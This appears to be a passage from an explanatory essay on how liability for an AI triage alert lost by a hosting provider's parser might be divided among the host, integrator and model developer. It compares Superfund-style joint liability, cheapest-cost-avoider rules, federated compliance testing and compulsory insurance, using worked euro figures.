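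One fix would be to make whoever combines two layers responsible for testing that they work together. Here that would be the host, which chose to run that model on that version of the serving software. The developer could not have tested every combination its customers might choose. Reed and colleagues would instead weigh each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Their approach works better when several companies contributed to a failure, but two courts could easily weigh the same facts differently.

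A test based on control can also reward neglect. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that if an operator's liability depends on how closely it controls an AI agent, it could escape liability by not controlling the agent. Similarly, a host could offer bare servers and leave the parser to its customers, many of whom know less about parsers than it does. Kolt would look at each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it.

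### Every contributor owes the loss until it proves its share

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US law on cleaning up polluted sites. Each company that contributed to the harm would be liable, and would have to prove that it owed less. (Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, has testified as an expert in lawsuits over AI and social media algorithms.)

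Superfund is harsher than that summary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it, and according to EPA's *Superfund Liability*, a company that sent any of the hazardous waste found at a site is liable even if it was careful and followed industry standards. If the harm can't be divided among the companies, any one of them may have to pay for the whole clean-up.

This rule would help the patient most at the start of his case, when he knows only that no doctor came. He could sue every company he could identify and leave each to explain its part in the failure. The host would gain nothing by deleting its logs, because without them it could not prove that it bore a smaller share of the responsibility.

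The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States* (2009) shows how a company can prove its share. A chemical distributor had polluted a site that included land it leased from two railways. The trial court multiplied the railways' share of the land (19%), the share of the time the lease had run (45%) and the share of the contamination that came from chemicals spilled on their land (two thirds):

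0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 = 5.6%, or about 6%

It added a margin for error and charged the railways 9% of the cost. The Supreme Court accepted this as a reasonable basis for the division. It also held that Shell, which had sold chemicals to the distributor and knew that some spilled on delivery, was not liable. A developer that only sells access to its model would probably compare itself to Shell.

A single injury has no equivalent of land area by which to divide responsibility. The patient would have been safe if either the parser or a check for missing calls had worked. The companies could not separate their contributions, so each would owe the full €400,000. Shares are easier to prove across many patients. In the earlier example of a partial fault, the model failed to produce 500 alerts and the host dropped another 475, so good records would support a split of 51% to 49%.

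**Small suppliers.** Suppose a three-person firm wrote the code that formats bed numbers for the assistant. Its code worked, but under this rule it has to prove that. If its lawyers cost €30,000, it spends 7.5 times as much as a 1% share of the loss. Superfund had the same problem. *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (1992), a study for ACUS, a US federal agency that reviews government procedures, warned that small contributors could spend several times their share on legal fees and similar costs.

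The agency now tries to settle early with companies that contributed less than about 1% of the waste, according to EPA's *Unique Parties and Superfund Liability*. It asks nothing of those that contributed a minuscule amount, and may reduce the bill for a company that cannot afford it. These concessions depend on measurable waste and an agency that negotiates with everyone. The patient's lawsuit involves neither, so lawmakers would have to write an exemption for suppliers whose components did not handle the alert.

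**Poor records.** A host that lost its logs through carelessness would deserve to pay. It is harder to blame a host that stored nothing because the hospital wanted no patient data kept. Such a host could still protect itself by keeping the launch command, the software versions and a daily count of alerts for each customer, none of which identifies a patient.

The integrator is in a worse position, because it needs the host's raw output to prove its own share. It could keep perfect records and still owe the full damages because another company had deleted a file. To avoid this, the law would have to hold missing evidence against the company that should have kept it.

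Hilbert's own method for setting the shares also fits the triage case badly. He divides an AI system into five layers of human intention: choosing the goal, training, deployment, use, and supervision afterwards. He would set each party's share by how far its intentions shaped the harmful output. Running the model on a server is not one of the five layers, and the host had no intentions about triage. The host might therefore be the hardest party to assign a share, even though it did the most to cause the injury.

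### The company that can prevent the harm most cheaply pays

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim for the lowest combined cost of accidents and precautions, and that the loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose that a hospital using the triage assistant has a 2% chance each year of an injury like this one, and that a precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precaution saves, on average:

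(2% − 0.5%) × €400,000 = €6,000 a year

| Who takes the precaution | What it does | Yearly cost | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Sends test alerts through the parser after every change | €5,000 | €1,000 |
| Integrator | Builds and maintains a check for missing calls | €20,000 | −€14,000 |
| Hospital | Pays nurses to recheck patients without an alert | €90,000 | −€84,000 |

Only the host's precaution is worth buying, so the host should bear the loss.

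The rule can give a company a reason to take a precaution that it would not take if the loss were split. In the earlier recourse example, a liability cap left the integrator with €270,000 of the loss, the developer with €80,000 and the host with €50,000. Under that split, the host's precaution would save the integrator €4,050 a year, the developer €1,200 and the host €750. The precaution costs €5,000, so no company would buy it alone, although together they would save €6,000. If the host bore the whole loss, it would have a reason to buy the precaution without negotiation, but a cap on its liability would remove that reason.

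However, courts would need figures that nobody has. The host's precaution is worth buying only if it cuts the risk by at least 1.25 percentage points, to 0.75% or less. It would not be worth buying if the remaining risk were 0.8% instead of 0.5%, a difference of about one injury every 333 years. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a similar objection by the economist Mario Rizzo, who thought that changing technology and the lack of an objective measure of social cost made it unrealistic to expect courts to identify the cheaper avoider.

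*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) offers a partial answer. Under its test, the court only has to decide which party was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result, without comparing the costs itself. Even that is awkward here, because the host knows what a parser test costs, while the integrator knows that a lost alert can lead to a patient losing his kidneys. The integrator could give the host the missing information by stating in their contract that its requests include emergency alerts.

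The answer also changes with scale. If the integrator serves 40 hospitals with the same risk, its €20,000 check protects all of them. Suppose the host already tests its parser, so the risk at each hospital is 0.5%, and the integrator's check would prevent three quarters of the remaining injuries:

40 × 0.375% × €400,000 = €60,000 a year

Both precautions are now worth their cost, but a rule that made the host pay for the whole loss would give the integrator no financial reason to build its check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party without liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it.

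The kind of company that can prevent a failure most cheaply also varies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports growing agreement among scholars, with many caveats, that AI developers can avoid losses more cheaply than users or operators. That may be true when a model gives dangerous answers, but in the triage case the model gave the right answer. A court would therefore have to apply the test to each failure rather than settle it once for the whole industry.

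### Developers and modifiers test together

Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes "federated compliance" for models that one company develops and another modifies. Testers would run the same tests on the original and modified models and compare the results. Developers could deposit their original models in a voluntary repository, and companies that modify them could record the changes in a registry.

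A developer that deposited nothing would face a legal presumption that its model was defective or that it was at fault. It could rebut this with documentation or by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the presumption would need new legislation.

The proposal works best when the question is whether fine-tuning caused the harm. Suppose the integrator had fine-tuned the triage model, and the original misses 5 of 100 urgent patients while the fine-tuned version misses 9. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the original missed 50 of 1,000 and the fine-tuned version missed 90, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The fine-tuning would then have made the model worse, though the original also missed patients.

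These duties to test, document and cooperate do not determine who pays the €400,000. A developer that ran every test could still owe compensation for a defective model, and an integrator that skipped them might owe nothing if its changes had no effect. Hacker and Holweg rely on liability law to decide who pays, with the tests as evidence. They would generally hold the modifier alone liable if the original model does not produce the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, and the original developer if it does. If both contributed, both may be jointly and severally liable.

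These tests could mislead in the triage case. The original and fine-tuned models both produce the alert, so on a healthy server both would pass, and the integrator would rightly suspect the host. But if the integrator ran both tests through Virginia, both would fail, and the original model would seem to be at fault. Testers would also have to run the same model on different hosts, as Moonshot does with its verifier. Hacker and Holweg want separate rules for hosts, but the duties they suggest, such as moderating content and publishing transparency reports, would not catch a faulty parser.

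Small firms could follow a lighter version that uses templates, codes of conduct and a structured review of who might be harmed. This would reduce their testing burden but not their liability to anyone injured.

### If the host is insolvent

Suppose the Virginia host goes bankrupt before it pays anything, and has no insurance. As in the American comparison, the patient collects €160,000 under several liability and the full €400,000 under joint and several liability, which the Product Liability Directive requires. If the integrator and the developer divide the host's share equally, each pays €200,000 instead of €80,000.

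| Proposed rule | Who pays if every company is solvent | What the patient gets if the host is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller of the failing layer pays | Host | Nothing |
| Every contributor owes the loss, and nobody can prove a smaller share | Any of them, with recourse against the others | €400,000 |
| Every contributor owes the loss, but the integrator and the developer each prove a 20% share | Each pays its share | €160,000 |
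| The cheapest preventer pays | Host | Nothing |
| Developers and modifiers test together | Not specified | Depends on liability law |

The two rules that put the whole loss on the host are therefore the riskiest for the patient. They work better for dividing the loss between the companies after he has been paid. The integrator would pay him and then recover everything from the host if it could. If it could not, the integrator would bear a loss it did not cause, but unlike the patient, it chose the host.

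The same problem arises under Superfund. The law firm Allen Matkins pointed out that after Burlington Northern, more "orphan shares", the shares of defunct or insolvent companies, could go unpaid because solvent companies would owe only for the harm they had caused. Superfund has a trust fund for sites where the government cannot find a responsible company that can pay, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the triage patient has no such fund.

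Under several liability, the patient's compensation also depends on percentages that people may assign in odd ways. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself, and had to reassign it after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. Depending on the method of counting, some of that blame went to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of these cases. If a jury moved 10 percentage points from the integrator to the triage patient, he would collect €120,000 from the two solvent companies instead of €160,000.

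Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under such a rule, jurors might adjust their percentages of fault so that a company barely at fault doesn't have to pay all the damages. Mock jurors rarely did this, even though a calculator showed them what each percentage would cost. However, they judged short written cases alone, and real jurors deliberate together. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides responsibility for certain discrimination claims between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault.

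### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could reduce the patient's risk under any of these rules by requiring hosts to carry liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. If the host's insurer had to pay victims even after the host went bankrupt, the patient would receive the missing €240,000 under several liability. Under a rule that made the host liable for the whole loss, he would receive all €400,000 if the required cover was high enough.

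Insurance could also encourage the right precaution, but only if the premium depends on whether the host takes it. If the host bears the whole loss, the expected cost at one hospital is €8,000 a year without parser tests and €2,000 with them. An insurer that added a quarter for its expenses and profit would charge €10,000 or €2,500, so the host would save €7,500 in premiums by spending €5,000 on tests. If the insurer charged every host the same premium, testing would not reduce the host's premium. The insurer would therefore have to ask for test records, which the integrator often cannot get.

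According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by late 2025. General liability policies might cover a developer whose agent injures someone as part of a tangible product, but they may not cover software such as the triage assistant. Insurers were also adding more exclusions as losses grew. That strengthens the case for compulsory insurance, but a legal requirement is of little use if no insurer will sell the cover.

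Insurers have reason to be cautious because a single setting can injure many people at once. If the Virginia parser had harmed one patient at each of 40 hospitals, the claims would have totaled €16 million. Hilbert describes two American schemes that spread losses more widely. All nuclear operators must contribute to pooled insurance, and a tax on every vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar AI fund could pay the triage patient before anyone found the parser fault.

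A levy of a tenth of a cent per request would raise €87,600 a year from a host that answers 10,000 requests an hour, or 87.6 million a year. That would cover the host's €240,000 share in less than three years. But a flat levy costs a careful host as much as a careless one, and a fund that pays without investigating may leave the parser broken for the next patient. Hilbert therefore presents such pools as a complement to fault-based liability.

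European lawmakers would also have to make the requirement apply to hosts in Virginia. They could do so by allowing the integrator to send emergency requests only to hosts that had proved they were insured.
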